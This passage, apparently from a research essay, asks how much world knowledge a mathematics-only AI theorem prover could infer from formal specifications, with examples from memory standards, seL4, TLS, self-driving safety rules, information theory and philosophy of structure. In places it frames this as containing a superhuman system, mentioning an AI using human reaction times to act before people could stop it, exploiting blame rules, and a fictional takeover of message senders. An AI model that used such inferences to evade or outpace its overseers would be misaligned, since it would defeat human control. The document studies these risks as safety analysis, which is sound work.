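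Error correction shows how a single theorem can combine mathematics with facts about the world. Rooney and Koyle, in *Micron DDR5 SDRAM*, explain that a DDR5 chip stores 8 check bits with every 128 bits of data so that it can correct any single wrong bit. The number 8 comes from pure mathematics. The r check bits have 2^r possible patterns, and the chip needs one for each of the 128 + r positions where an error could occur and one for no error, so 2^r must be at least 129 + r. Seven check bits are too few, because 128 is less than 136, and eight are enough, because 256 is more than 137. A prover that knows only mathematics could work this out, but not that errors are rare enough for correcting one per 136 bits to be worthwhile. To prove that the chip returns the right data, engineers have to assume that at most one of the 136 bits is wrong.

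Some constants reveal more about people than about chips. Rooney and Koyle describe a function that checks the whole memory for errors within a recommended 24 hours. That period, 86,400 seconds, is the length of a day on Earth and has no obvious basis in how memory cells work. The number 8,192 is 2 to the 13th power, as one would expect from engineers who count in powers of two.

The full document reveals far more than any formula an engineer would extract from it. JEDEC's 2012 standard opens with a street address in Arlington, Virginia, a telephone number, remarks about patents and lawyers, and a plea in capital letters not to violate the law by copying the document, which implies that there are laws and that people break them. In the table of refresh times, several entries for 16-gigabit chips read "TBD" ("to be determined"), so a reader could infer that the engineers expected chip capacities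 to grow. A developer who pasted the whole standard into the prover's input to supply a few numbers would pass on all of this as well. JEDEC has kept revising its standards, most recently with *DDR5 SDRAM* (2025), and a prover that received successive editions could also see which problems the engineers had discovered in between.

### An operating system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps programs from interfering with one another. The developers of a kernel called seL4 have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Most software relies on the memory described above without any mention of refreshing, and seL4 is no exception. Its proofs treat memory as something that holds values until an instruction changes them. Whether the chips live up to this is one of the assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*,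 a list that also includes the following:

- About 340 lines of code in assembly language, which programmers write almost directly in the processor's own instructions, are correct. (The figure is for ARM processors.)
- Nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- The processor's caches, which keep copies of recently used data, do not affect the kernel's behaviour.
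- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a consistent initial state.
- Devices that can access memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.

The proof that secrets do not leak from one program to another also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers know this is false. Their model leaves out timing, for example, so the proof does not cover a program that learns something from how long an operation takes.

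For a human reader, the list is a good short introduction to how a verified computer can still go wrong, but a prover might not see most of it. Some of the assumptions, including those about caches, are formulas in the proof. Others hold in the model only because it leaves out the possibility that they fail. seL4's developers point out that a cosmic ray can change memory at random, in which case their theorems no longer apply. The model has no cosmic rays, so no formula needs to rule them out, and a prover working with that model would get no hint that such things happen.

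Assuming that something won't happen differs from leaving the possibility out of the model. The condition about refreshing suggests that memory can fail, while a model in which memory never fails gives no hint of this. Engineers can therefore keep many facts about hardware from a prover by giving it a cruder model. People who rely on the theorem then have to make sure by other means that the missing facts don't matter. If they wanted the seL4 proof to cover timing, they would have to describe how long the processor takes to execute its instructions, which would reveal more about processors to the prover.

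Even a crude model of a processor contains a lot of information. The proofs about the seL4 kernel cover its C code and, for some types of processor, the binary code that the machine runs. To reason about binary code, a prover needs to know how each of its instructions changes the processor's registers and memory. It also needs the rules that decide which parts of memory an ordinary program can reach, since the kernel uses these to protect itself. The model states all of this explicitly, in as much detail as a programmer's manual. Of the specifications in this section, the processor model bears most directly on the hope that a prover will be unable to reason about the machine it runs on, because that machine may well use the same instructions, although the prover can't tell from the formulas whether it does.

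The requirements also reveal something about the people whose programs run on the machine. The seL4 developers prove that a program cannot change another program's data without permission and cannot read its secrets. People would want these guarantees only if some programs were faulty or hostile, which implies that some programmers make mistakes or intend harm.

### Secure connections

Specifications of security protocols make conflict between parties explicit. Transport Layer Security, or TLS, protects most communication on the web. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out three guarantees: only the two ends of a connection can read the data, nobody can change it unnoticed, and the client can be sure which server it has reached. These guarantees should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network. Earlier versions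 of TLS failed to uphold them several times, according to *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, and academic researchers helped design version 1.3.

Much of the work on proofs about TLS uses the Dolev–Yao model, in which the attacker is a set of rules for obtaining messages. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) explains that the model treats encryption as a symbolic operation, without going into the bits, and that verification means working out what an attacker could derive from its initial knowledge and the messages it sees. Write K for the set of messages the attacker knows, and {m}k for the message m encrypted with the key k. A simple version has four rules:

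- Every message that anyone sends over the network enters K.
- If m and k are in K, then {m}k is in K.
- If {m}k and k are in K, then m is in K.
- The attacker can deliver any message in K to anyone, under any name, and can stop any message from arriving.

The model has no rule for getting m from {m}k without k. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which uses the model to verify an extension of TLS, calls this assumption perfect encryption.

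In a very small protocol, a client and a server share a key k, and the client sends a secret s as {s}k. The engineers want to prove that s never enters K. At the start the attacker has neither k nor s. The proof rests on the claim that, in every message the attacker knows, s appears only inside an encryption with k, and k appears only as the key of an encryption. This is true at the start, and it is true of {s}k. The attacker can make or open encryptions only with keys it knows, and k is not among them, so neither step can make the claim false. The claim therefore holds however long the attacker continues, and s never enters K.

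Proofs about TLS itself involve many more messages and rules, so researchers use specialised programs, mainly Tamarin and ProVerif. Researchers began this work before the standard was final. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), a paper about formal specifications of protocols, a Tamarin model of the 21st draft exposed behaviour that weakened authentication in some implementations. *LURK-T* (2025) later updated a ProVerif model of the 18th draft to match the published standard and proved its security against the same kind of attacker.

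A prover that receives such a model learns that there are parties who hold secrets, and that another party can read, forge and block everything they send. The more refined requirements add to this. Rescorla asks for forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a party's long-term key should not be able to read that party's earlier conversations. One way to put it is:

*If the attacker learns the session key of a connection, then it either stole that key itself or had a party's long-term key before the two sides finished setting up the connection.*

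To express this, the model must include an event in which the attacker obtains someone's long-term key. The prover therefore learns that keys can fall into the wrong hands and that the designers want to limit the damage when that happens. Rescorla also wants to conceal the client's identity from attackers who tamper with the connection. A formula for that requirement contains the idea that a party might not want others to know who it is.

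It is unclear how much of this is knowledge about people. The formulas represent the attacker as just four rules, and mathematicians study games between opponents without thinking of actual rivals. The model does not identify the parties as people or include a reason for anyone to want to read their messages. It is also a worst case. Designers assume that the attacker controls every network, though no real attacker does, so that the theorem also holds against weaker attackers. A prover that took the model as a description of the internet would greatly overestimate how hostile the internet is.

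Still, the model includes sending a message under someone else's name, which is a basic form of deception. A mathematics-only prover would otherwise rarely encounter this idea in connection with anything real. But it would still have no information about what makes people believe a lie, which matters much more for manipulating them.

TLS also contains much incidental evidence, most of it left over from the protocol's history. When a client starts a connection using TLS 1.3, it sets a version field to 0x0303, which stands for TLS 1.2, and gives the true version elsewhere in the message. Rescorla explains that some older servers do not follow the specification and may drop the connection when they receive a version number they don't recognize. A formal model that included both fields would contain a constant that misstates the version, and a reader could guess from it that the designers had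 to support older machines.

TLS 1.3 also lets the client and server each send a short dummy message that made sense in earlier versions and that the other side must now ignore. Many networks have firewalls and similar devices between the client and the server, and researchers found that a significant number of these misbehaved when handling TLS 1.3. The dummy messages help connections get past them. No proof about the two parties would use these messages, so an attentive reader could conclude that they are there because of something between the client and the server.

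Even a change of name can carry information. Rescorla's edition replaces the term "master secret" with "main secret" but leaves the old word in one label inside a formula. That label is a string of characters that goes into a calculation, so changing it would stop new software from working with old. The renaming has nothing to do with cryptography, and a reader would need to know some human history to understand it.

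### Safe following distances

A specification for a self-driving car has to describe other drivers as well as machines. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving technology company, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They try to prove that a car will never cause an accident, not that it will never be in one, because a car with others on all sides can't prevent them from driving into it.

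To define who causes an accident, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into five "common sense" rules, which include not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor. The simplest rule is not to hit someone from behind, which in a single lane means keeping a safe distance.

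In the worst case they consider, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The driver behind takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up during that time, then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The rear car needs a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
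- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time.
- b is the least that the rear car brakes afterwards.
- B is the most that the front car brakes.

Two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at b = 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at B = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the rear car covers 30 + 1 = 31 metres and reaches a speed of 32 metres per second. It then needs 32² / 8 = 128 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

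If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than B or drives backwards. Both conditions are domain assumptions, as are the limits on the rear car's own acceleration and braking.

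The part of the formula that gives stopping distances is pure mathematics. Anything that slows down at a constant rate b from a speed v covers v² / 2b before it stops, and a prover can derive this without any information about cars. The information about the world is in the limits on braking, which reveal that a moving car cannot stop instantly. This is an everyday effect of inertia, although the formula contains nothing about mass or force.

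The response time ρ can reveal how quickly people react. If ρ were 0.1 seconds and everything else stayed the same, the safe distance would fall from 102.75 to about 60.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a self-driving car usually responds faster than a human driver, and allow different values for the two. A specification that covered both would show that one kind of driver is much slower than the other. With only one value, the prover could not tell whether the delay came from a person, a computer or the brakes. But a figure of about a second for human drivers would be useful to any system trying to act before people could stop it.

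The limit B is partly a fact about brakes and partly a convention. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the front car may be able to brake harder than B, and that the driver behind has no way of knowing. If drivers had to allow for any possible braking, B would be infinite and the last term of the formula would vanish. The safe distance in the example would then be 159 metres, as if the front car were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Regulators should therefore set values that drivers may reasonably assume of one another, perhaps with different values for wet or icy roads. A prover that treated B = 8 as a law of physics would be wrong, because the number also reflects how much risk people accept in order to travel.

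The rule also puts the whole burden on the rear car. The front car may brake at any moment without warning, as long as it stays within B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider also requiring the front car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. It might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same moment. The one-sided rule avoids this conflict, and it matches the ordinary view that a driver who gets hit from behind is not at fault.

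Whether the prover learns that view as a stated fact depends on how the engineers write the specification. If they include only the safe distance and the duty to brake, the formulas cover what the rear car must do and give at most incidental evidence of the idea of fault. If they also define which car is responsible for a collision, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do, the prover has a rule that people use to assign blame. When two cars head towards each other in one lane, their specification requires the one going the wrong way to brake harder. A single braking limit for both cars would be enough for the physics, and the second is there because people have agreed on a correct direction to drive.

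A rule for assigning blame is a small human model of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant worry about, because it gives a system information about how people judge it. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* describes a more ambitious aim, a foundation that "formalizes all aspects of human judgment in the context of driving". A prover with such a specification could look for a way of driving in which a car has many collisions but is never to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly guard against this with a rule that a car must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. But that rule also gives the prover more information about what people expect.

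Requirements can also reveal how much harm people will accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. They think society would accept self-driving cars only if the rate were a thousand times lower, at one per billion hours, and they base this target on air bags and aviation. If engineers wrote this target into a requirement, the prover would have a figure for the risk of death that people accept from machines. It could tell that people tolerate a thousand times as much risk from each other only if the specification also included the rate for human drivers.

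### Facts about machines, physics and people

The table lists the main examples. Some facts could go under more than one heading. Charge leakage, for example, is a physical process that people notice in a machine.

| Specification item | Fact disclosed | Stated or incidental | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 memory keeps its data if every row gets a refresh within 64 ms | Memory loses its data if nothing restores it | Incidental | Physics |
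| The time halves to 32 ms above 85 °C | Heat speeds up the loss | Incidental | Physics |
| A limit on how often the computer may activate neighbouring rows | Which rows lie next to each other | Stated | Machines |
| The same limit | Heavy use of one row can disturb its neighbours | Incidental | Physics |
| A full check for memory errors every 24 hours | The designers organise their time in days | Incidental | People |
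| A model of the processor's instructions in the seL4 proofs | How a program controls a processor | Stated | Machines |
| An assumption that other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | Some devices can reach memory without the processor | Incidental | Machines |
| An attacker who controls the network in proofs about TLS | Some parties have secrets that others may try to obtain | Stated, as a worst case | People |
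| An event in which the attacker obtains a long-term key | Keys can fall into the wrong hands | Stated | People |
| A dummy message that the receiver ignores | Devices between the two parties interfere with connections | Incidental | Machines |
| Limits on how hard cars brake | A moving car needs time and distance to stop | Stated | Physics |
| A response time of 1 second for human drivers | People take about a second to react | Stated | People |
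| A duty to keep a safe distance that binds only the rear car | People usually blame the driver behind | Incidental, unless the specification defines responsibility | People |

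## How much a prover could infer from a specification

P3, the premise that a prover gains world knowledge from a description of the world, is plainly true of what the description states. A prover that reads that a lift travels another 8 inches after its motor turns off has learned a fact about a lift. It is harder to say how much more a prover could infer. A memory standard contains hints that stored charge leaks away, and a very capable prover might use them to infer the physics of silicon or the habits of engineers. If so, even a short specification could teach a prover things its developers were counting on it not to know.

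### The information bound

Information theory measures what a text reveals by how much it reduces a reader's uncertainty. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Let X be a specification and Y the facts about the world that developers would like to keep from the prover. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which reading X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it cannot exceed the length of X in bits. Thinking harder does not raise it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state this as the data processing inequality:

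I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where t is any calculation at all. Whatever a prover works out from a specification, the result contains no more information about the world than the specification did.

A specification of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, supplies at most 8,000 bits about everything outside it. The real figure is lower because much of any formal text is predictable; for example, brackets close and names recur. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *That Alien Message* that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability a reader still spreads over the possible hypotheses, and that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version.

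Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a specification mentions an attacker. Finding a mention would provide about ten bits of information, but because a mention is so unlikely, the expected information from looking, averaged over both outcomes, is about a hundredth of a bit.

Yudkowsky adds that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it doesn't correlate with in any world the reader considers possible. An example comes from *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets*, a LessWrong post about superintelligent "math oracles" that would work only on abstract problems. The post suggests that an oracle trained to predict prime numbers might also learn something about nature, since cicada life cycles follow primes. A commenter replied that the primes are the same on planets with and without cicadas, so knowing them barely changes the odds that cicadas exist.

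How much a reader can infer from a text depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a specification refers to a component by its number in a catalogue of a million parts. The number carries about 20 bits. An engineer with the catalogue can look up the part's maker, voltage and price, which might fill a page. A short text can therefore seem to reveal far more than its length allows, but the extra information comes from the catalogue. A prover without the catalogue has the same 20 bits and can only use them to recognize the number if it appears again.

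### Inferring that people count in tens

An invented example shows how quickly a few constants can provide evidence. A mathematics-only prover starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the people who write its specifications count in tens. It then notices that some constants, such as 300 and 4,500, end in two zeros in base ten. People who count in tens might pick such a number a fifth of the time, while people who paid no attention to tens would pick one about one time in a hundred by chance. Each round constant is therefore 20 times as likely if the writers count in tens.

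By Bayes' rule, the prover multiplies its odds by 20 for each independent round constant. The odds start at 1:1,000 and rise to 1:50 after one constant, 2:5 after two, and 8:1 after three. The prover is then about 89% confident of something that is not stated anywhere in the specification.

The result depends on these numbers, which are only illustrative. If the specification gives a limit of 300 and then another limit defined as twice the first, the second is not independent and adds almost no evidence. Under the same assumptions, each constant that is not round multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81, so ten of them would bring the odds back down to roughly even. A prover that started at 1 to 1,000,000 would be at only 1 to 125 after three round constants and would need five to think the hypothesis more likely than not.

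The prover would also need to have considered where its problems come from, or it would have no hypothesis to update. It could learn about number bases from mathematics, but not about authors. Even once it was sure that its problems were written by someone who used base ten, it would have no particular reason to connect that with fingers.

Something similar happened in 2022, when a LessWrong user posted a file of unexplained binary data and challenged readers to find the program that had produced it. In the thread, *Contest: An Alien Message*, one solver noticed that the first few numbers were 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Written as fractions, the early numbers had denominators with no prime factors other than 2 and 5. The program started from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, which its author had typed in. The factors of 5 were therefore evidence of a person who writes decimals. The solvers also write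 decimals, so they were well placed to notice this.

### The falling apple

*That Alien Message* is a short story with an accompanying argument. In a world full of people as clever as Einstein, the stars begin to flicker, conveying one bit per second. The flickering stops after about 4.2 million bits, or a month and a half. People work for years to narrow the possible explanations to two, one of which is that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture, ten years later, fits that theory and none of the leading versions of its rival. People eventually understand the senders well enough to manipulate them and take over the senders' world.

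Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He grants that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, but argues that people who raise this limit tend to assume without reason that it is modest by everyday standards, since even a supernova's power is limited.

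A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI has worked out how the file encodes an image. Titotal also accepts that the first few frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds, and that the AI might discover solid objects, three dimensions and constant acceleration. After that, each frame adds less. The twenty-first frame of a steady fall contains little that was not in the first twenty, and a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than one from a cheap camera.

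What the frames lack is evidence that masses attract each other. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

(6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds this would move each apple a little over a nanometre. (titotal gives about a tenth of that because of a mistake with the apple's mass.) No webcam could detect this movement, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. If anything, two apples falling side by side without approaching each other look like evidence against Newton's theory. The AI could reconcile this with the theory by supposing that an enormous unseen mass lies below the picture, but it could also suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. titotal then reveals that the two images in the post, of an apple and some grass, were computer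 graphics made by software that contained no theory of gravity.

Several readers defended parts of Yudkowsky's claim. One argued that the apple does not favour Newton over Einstein either, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as natural. Others looked for evidence besides the fall, such as the shadows on the apple, the way water droplets bend light, or the fact that somebody had made a picture and shown it to the AI. Readers also discussed how a hypothesis that explains the frames must describe a camera, a planet and an apple as well as the laws of physics, and how those objects could take more bits to describe than the laws.

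Much of the disagreement is over what counts as deducing a theory. titotal remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them. A mathematics-only prover would probably know the geometry that general relativity uses, and could write down Einstein's equations as one system among many. But it could not deduce from the frames which system is correct, because the rival explanations predict the same pixels.

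The reply from titotal is weaker when applied to a specification than to a webcam. It stresses that physicists found their laws by isolating one variable at a time, often with purpose-built equipment, but the engineers who write a specification have already done that work. For example, a rule for safe following distances gives the prover a response time and two braking limits as separate symbols, where a video would show only traffic. But engineers also leave out whatever the proof does not need, so a specification has no incidental details, such as shadows or droplets, for the prover to study.

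Even in Yudkowsky's story, people use more than the first picture to defeat the senders. They watch many more pictures, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and read the senders' physics papers before they act.

### An address for the Earth

A commenter on *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets* estimated that the universe's laws and starting conditions could be specified in a matter of kilobits, and that locating the Earth would take fewer than 50 more bits, 24 for its distance from some origin and 24 for its direction.

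That is too low. The commenter takes the observable universe to have a radius of 45 billion light-years, and 24 bits can distinguish only about 17 million distances. A sphere of that radius, divided into cells one light-year wide, contains about

(4/3)π × (45 × 10⁹)³ ≈ 3.8 × 10³²

cells. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 108, so picking out one cell takes about 108 bits. Picking out one year in the Earth's 4.5 billion takes another 32, where the commenter allowed 20. The commenter's conclusion survives the correction, since 140 bits fit into 18 characters of ordinary text.

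The 108-bit address identifies a cell only to a reader who knows where the coordinates start and what the cells contain. A prover without that knowledge would have only a string of 108 zeros and ones.

The laws of physics might have a short description, but a prover that somehow inferred them would still lack nearly everything that is true of this planet in particular. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that the universe as a whole may have an extremely short description if quantum mechanics holds without exception and every possible outcome occurs. Describing the single outcome that its inhabitants observe would still take an enormous amount of information, just as one sentence can define all the numbers between 0 and 1 while writing out a typical one takes endless digits.

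### The cost of computation

The same commenter thought that shortage of data was the wrong thing to focus on, because even if someone handed over the program that generates the universe, nobody would have enough computing power to run it. The shortest description of a body of data may take an enormous amount of computation to find or use, and practical systems need less computation because they take in far more data. The commenter's example was GPT-3, which learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text. The post's author objected that a search need not be exhaustive and that cleverer methods could reduce the computation required.

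Xu and colleagues offer a measure that takes this cost into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader can actually carry out. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the reader uses the best of these methods without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is what remains after seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose Y is whether a long encrypted message contains an order to attack, and both answers are equally likely. The encrypted text determines the answer in principle, so it contains one bit of information about Y. For a reader who cannot break the encryption, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises it to one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, but not beyond the limit set by the data processing inequality.

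The limit on what can be inferred from a specification is the same for a superhuman prover as for an engineer, but the prover could get much closer to it, particularly where the work consists of drawing consequences. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions AlphaZero, which became superhuman using only the rules of its games. Given a detailed model of a processor, a prover might likewise find instruction sequences with effects that the processor's designers never noticed. Those effects follow from the model, so the prover would not need to guess anything about the world.

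Other inferences may be out of reach for even the most capable prover. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs whose output is believed to be indistinguishable from coin tosses by any feasible calculation. A file produced by one has a very short explanation, but a reader has no practical way to find it. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), the order of the evidence can also change what a reader with limited computing power can learn from the same data.

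The LessWrong contests show that the length of an explanation is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The first file contained 2,095 numbers, generated by a rule that takes two earlier numbers x and y and writes down xy + 1, x − y and y − x, with an extra step to keep them small. Readers solved it in two days of the two weeks allowed, according to *Alien Message Contest: Solution*. For the sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, another user wrote a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run, and expected to be "shocked" if anyone solved it. Both puzzles were meant for people working in their spare time, and AI systems can now search far more widely. The pseudorandom case is better evidence of a lasting limit, although it rests on an unproved conjecture.

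### Reading an unknown code

The first contest was easy partly because the file used a standard format for storing numbers, which one reader recognized early. A mathematics-only prover would know the logical language of its specifications, but not what the names in them refer to. It would have to work that out from how the names relate to one another.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, study when this is possible. They ask whether someone could translate whale communication without any translated examples. In one of their models, each language describes a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. They illustrate it with three Welsh sentences, including "bwytaodd siarc siarc". An English speaker who knows that sharks eat sharks can guess that "siarc" means "shark", and then identify the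 other animals from what eats what.

For this model they prove that, with at least 99% probability, the best-fitting translation has an error rate of at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things in the reader's own network, r is the number in the unknown network, d is the average number of links per thing, and m is the number of sentences available. The quantity α measures how closely the two networks agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement.

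Adding sentences shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so ambiguities can remain even with unlimited text. Halving the agreement quadruples the first term. Doubling the number of links cuts the first term in half, which suggests that a large, densely connected specification is easier to decode than a small one.

All of this assumes that the prover has a network to compare with the specification. A prover trained on human text has one, and might recognize a braking system even if its engineers had replaced every name with a meaningless label. A mathematics-only prover has no network of facts about animals or cars, so in the model its α would be 0 and it could only guess. The model uses random networks, unlike real specifications, but the need for common ground does not depend on the randomness.

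### What general principles leave open

Drexler makes a similar point about vocabulary, which he thinks nobody can guess without specific knowledge. Words are accidents of history, so a learner cannot infer them from sources unconnected with the language. Even if a prover had a list of 1,000 words and a list of their 1,000 meanings, and only had to match them up, there would be 1,000! ways to do so. Choosing the right one takes about 8,500 bits of information, which the prover can get only from what it reads.

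Drexler also applies this to plans. A plan that is both specific and directed at the outside world must contain a good deal of contingent information. He argues that if developers leave such information out of a system and control what goes in, they can prevent the system from acquiring it later.

People who decide what to tell the system also have to consider what it could infer, and Drexler is less confident about that. He thinks the limits of inference will sometimes be clear. But how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge", and inference from one field to another may be broad and unpredictable.

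The information bound helps most when a specification is small. If the constants in a rule for following distances take 50 bits, the prover cannot get more than 50 bits about the world from their values, however capable it is. A one-megabyte processor model could contain up to eight million bits, enough for tens of thousands of addresses like the Earth's. The length of a specification that large would be of little help to developers, who would have to judge what the prover could work out from it.

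## Whether formal structure without meanings counts as knowledge

A text can contain a lot of information without teaching its reader anything about the world. A philosophical objection of this kind applies to P3, the premise that a prover gains world knowledge from a description of the world. A prover receives the description as symbols and rules, and it can follow the rules without learning what the symbols stand for.

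The proof about reverse thrust assumes that four conditions hold at exactly the same moments: reverse thrust is available, wheel pulses are arriving, the wheels are turning, and the plane is moving on the runway. The assumptions are still true if we replace moments with whole numbers and read the four conditions as "n is even", "n² is even", "n + 2 is even" and "the last digit of n is even". The same proof, line for line, is then about even numbers. A mathematics-only prover could take the whole specification to be about even numbers too.

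### Newman's argument against Russell

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that people know the qualities of their own perceptions but only the structure of the rest of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He first explains that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a map of a group of people might have a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone.

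Suppose that all anyone knows about some collection of things is that *some* relation among them has a certain structure W. Newman's argument then goes as follows:

1. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, and any set of pairs will do.
2. Draw W as dots and lines, and take any collection with as many things as there are dots.
3. Assign each thing to a dot, and call two things "related" if a line joins their dots.
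4. This relation has the structure W, so the claim was bound to be true of any collection of that size.

The claim therefore establishes only how many things the collection contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* restates the point by saying that only this number remains to be discovered by observation.

One of Newman's examples is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. The acquaintances form a ring. Four people make six pairs, each of which may or may not be acquainted, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, of which only 3 are rings. If all the patterns were equally likely beforehand, learning that the acquaintances form a ring would provide log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits, of information. But learning only that *some* relation connects the four people in a ring would provide no information, because some relation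 connects any four objects in a ring.

Newman argues that Russell could not have met the objection by counting only real relations and not arbitrary lists of pairs, because real relations are too easy to find. Suppose four objects have the names a, α, β and γ, and the structure W links the first to each of the other three but none of those three to one another. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has this structure, and it is more than a list of pairs. It is trivial, but knowing only which things a relation connects is not enough to tell whether it is trivial or important. Newman concludes that people must know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two events to happen near each other.

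A prover given a specification with meaningless names seems to face the same problem as people do under Russell's theory of structural knowledge. If each name means only "some relation or other", the prover can learn little more from a consistent specification than that the world contains enough things. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* replies that Russell can be read in two ways. On one reading, structural knowledge does amount to a claim about how many objects there are. On the other, it is far from trivial, because it singles out a particular structure and so reveals how the objects are related, though not which objects they are.

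The second reading helps P3 less than it seems to. A prover that receives a specification has a particular structure to work with, but a good mathematician could have written down the same structure without seeing the specification. The specification adds only the fact that someone chose to send this structure rather than another, and a prover that never considers where its problems come from cannot use that fact.

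### Putnam's argument and two replies

In *Models and Reality* (1980), the philosopher Hilary Putnam extends the problem to entire theories. He starts from a puzzle in logic: one can prove in set theory that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, but the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that if the usual axioms of set theory are true of any collection, they are also true of one with no more members than there are whole numbers. The axioms therefore cannot fix their own intended interpretation. Putnam argues that a formal version of the whole of science couldn't do so either, even combined with every measurement anyone will ever make.

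The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example of three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. Let "Bolt" stand for 3, "Powell" for 5 and "Gatlin" for 4, and let "Jamaican" mean "odd". All three sentences are still true. Putnam's general argument reinterprets a theory of everything in the same way. If the theory is consistent, and both it and the world contain infinitely many things, then logic guarantees a way of matching its words to parts of the world that makes it true. It would follow that an ideal theory could never turn out to be false, which hardly anyone can accept.

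Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, looks for the mistake in how words get their meanings. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, because the other words in the description already have meanings. Descriptions cannot give every word its meaning at once if only the logical words have meanings at the start. A mathematics-only prover would be in almost exactly that position, since it would start with only logic and mathematics.

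Lewis therefore thinks something besides description must tie words to things. Many philosophers suggest causes, so that "wheel" refers to wheels because wheels led people to use the word. Putnam answers that a theory about causes is just more words, which can also be reinterpreted. Lewis replies that a correct interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about it true. He prefers a constraint based on some classes of things being more natural than others. Silver things are a good candidate for what a word refers to, while an object made up of miscellaneous parts, including a nearby sparrow and Lewis's left shoe, is a poor one.

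If Lewis is right, the word "wheels" in a specification may refer to wheels regardless of how the prover interprets it. But that wouldn't give the prover any way to find out what the word refers to.

Van Fraassen (1997) gives another reply in *Putnam's Paradox*, which has the same main title as Lewis's article. He argues that people can reject a strange interpretation of their own language by saying that "cat" has to stand for cats, because they already know how to use the word. He accepts that this doesn't help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. He also compares the problem to putting coordinates on a perfect sphere, where nobody can single out one of the many possible systems because no point differs from any other. People can single one out on the Earth because they have an independent way to identify the North Pole.

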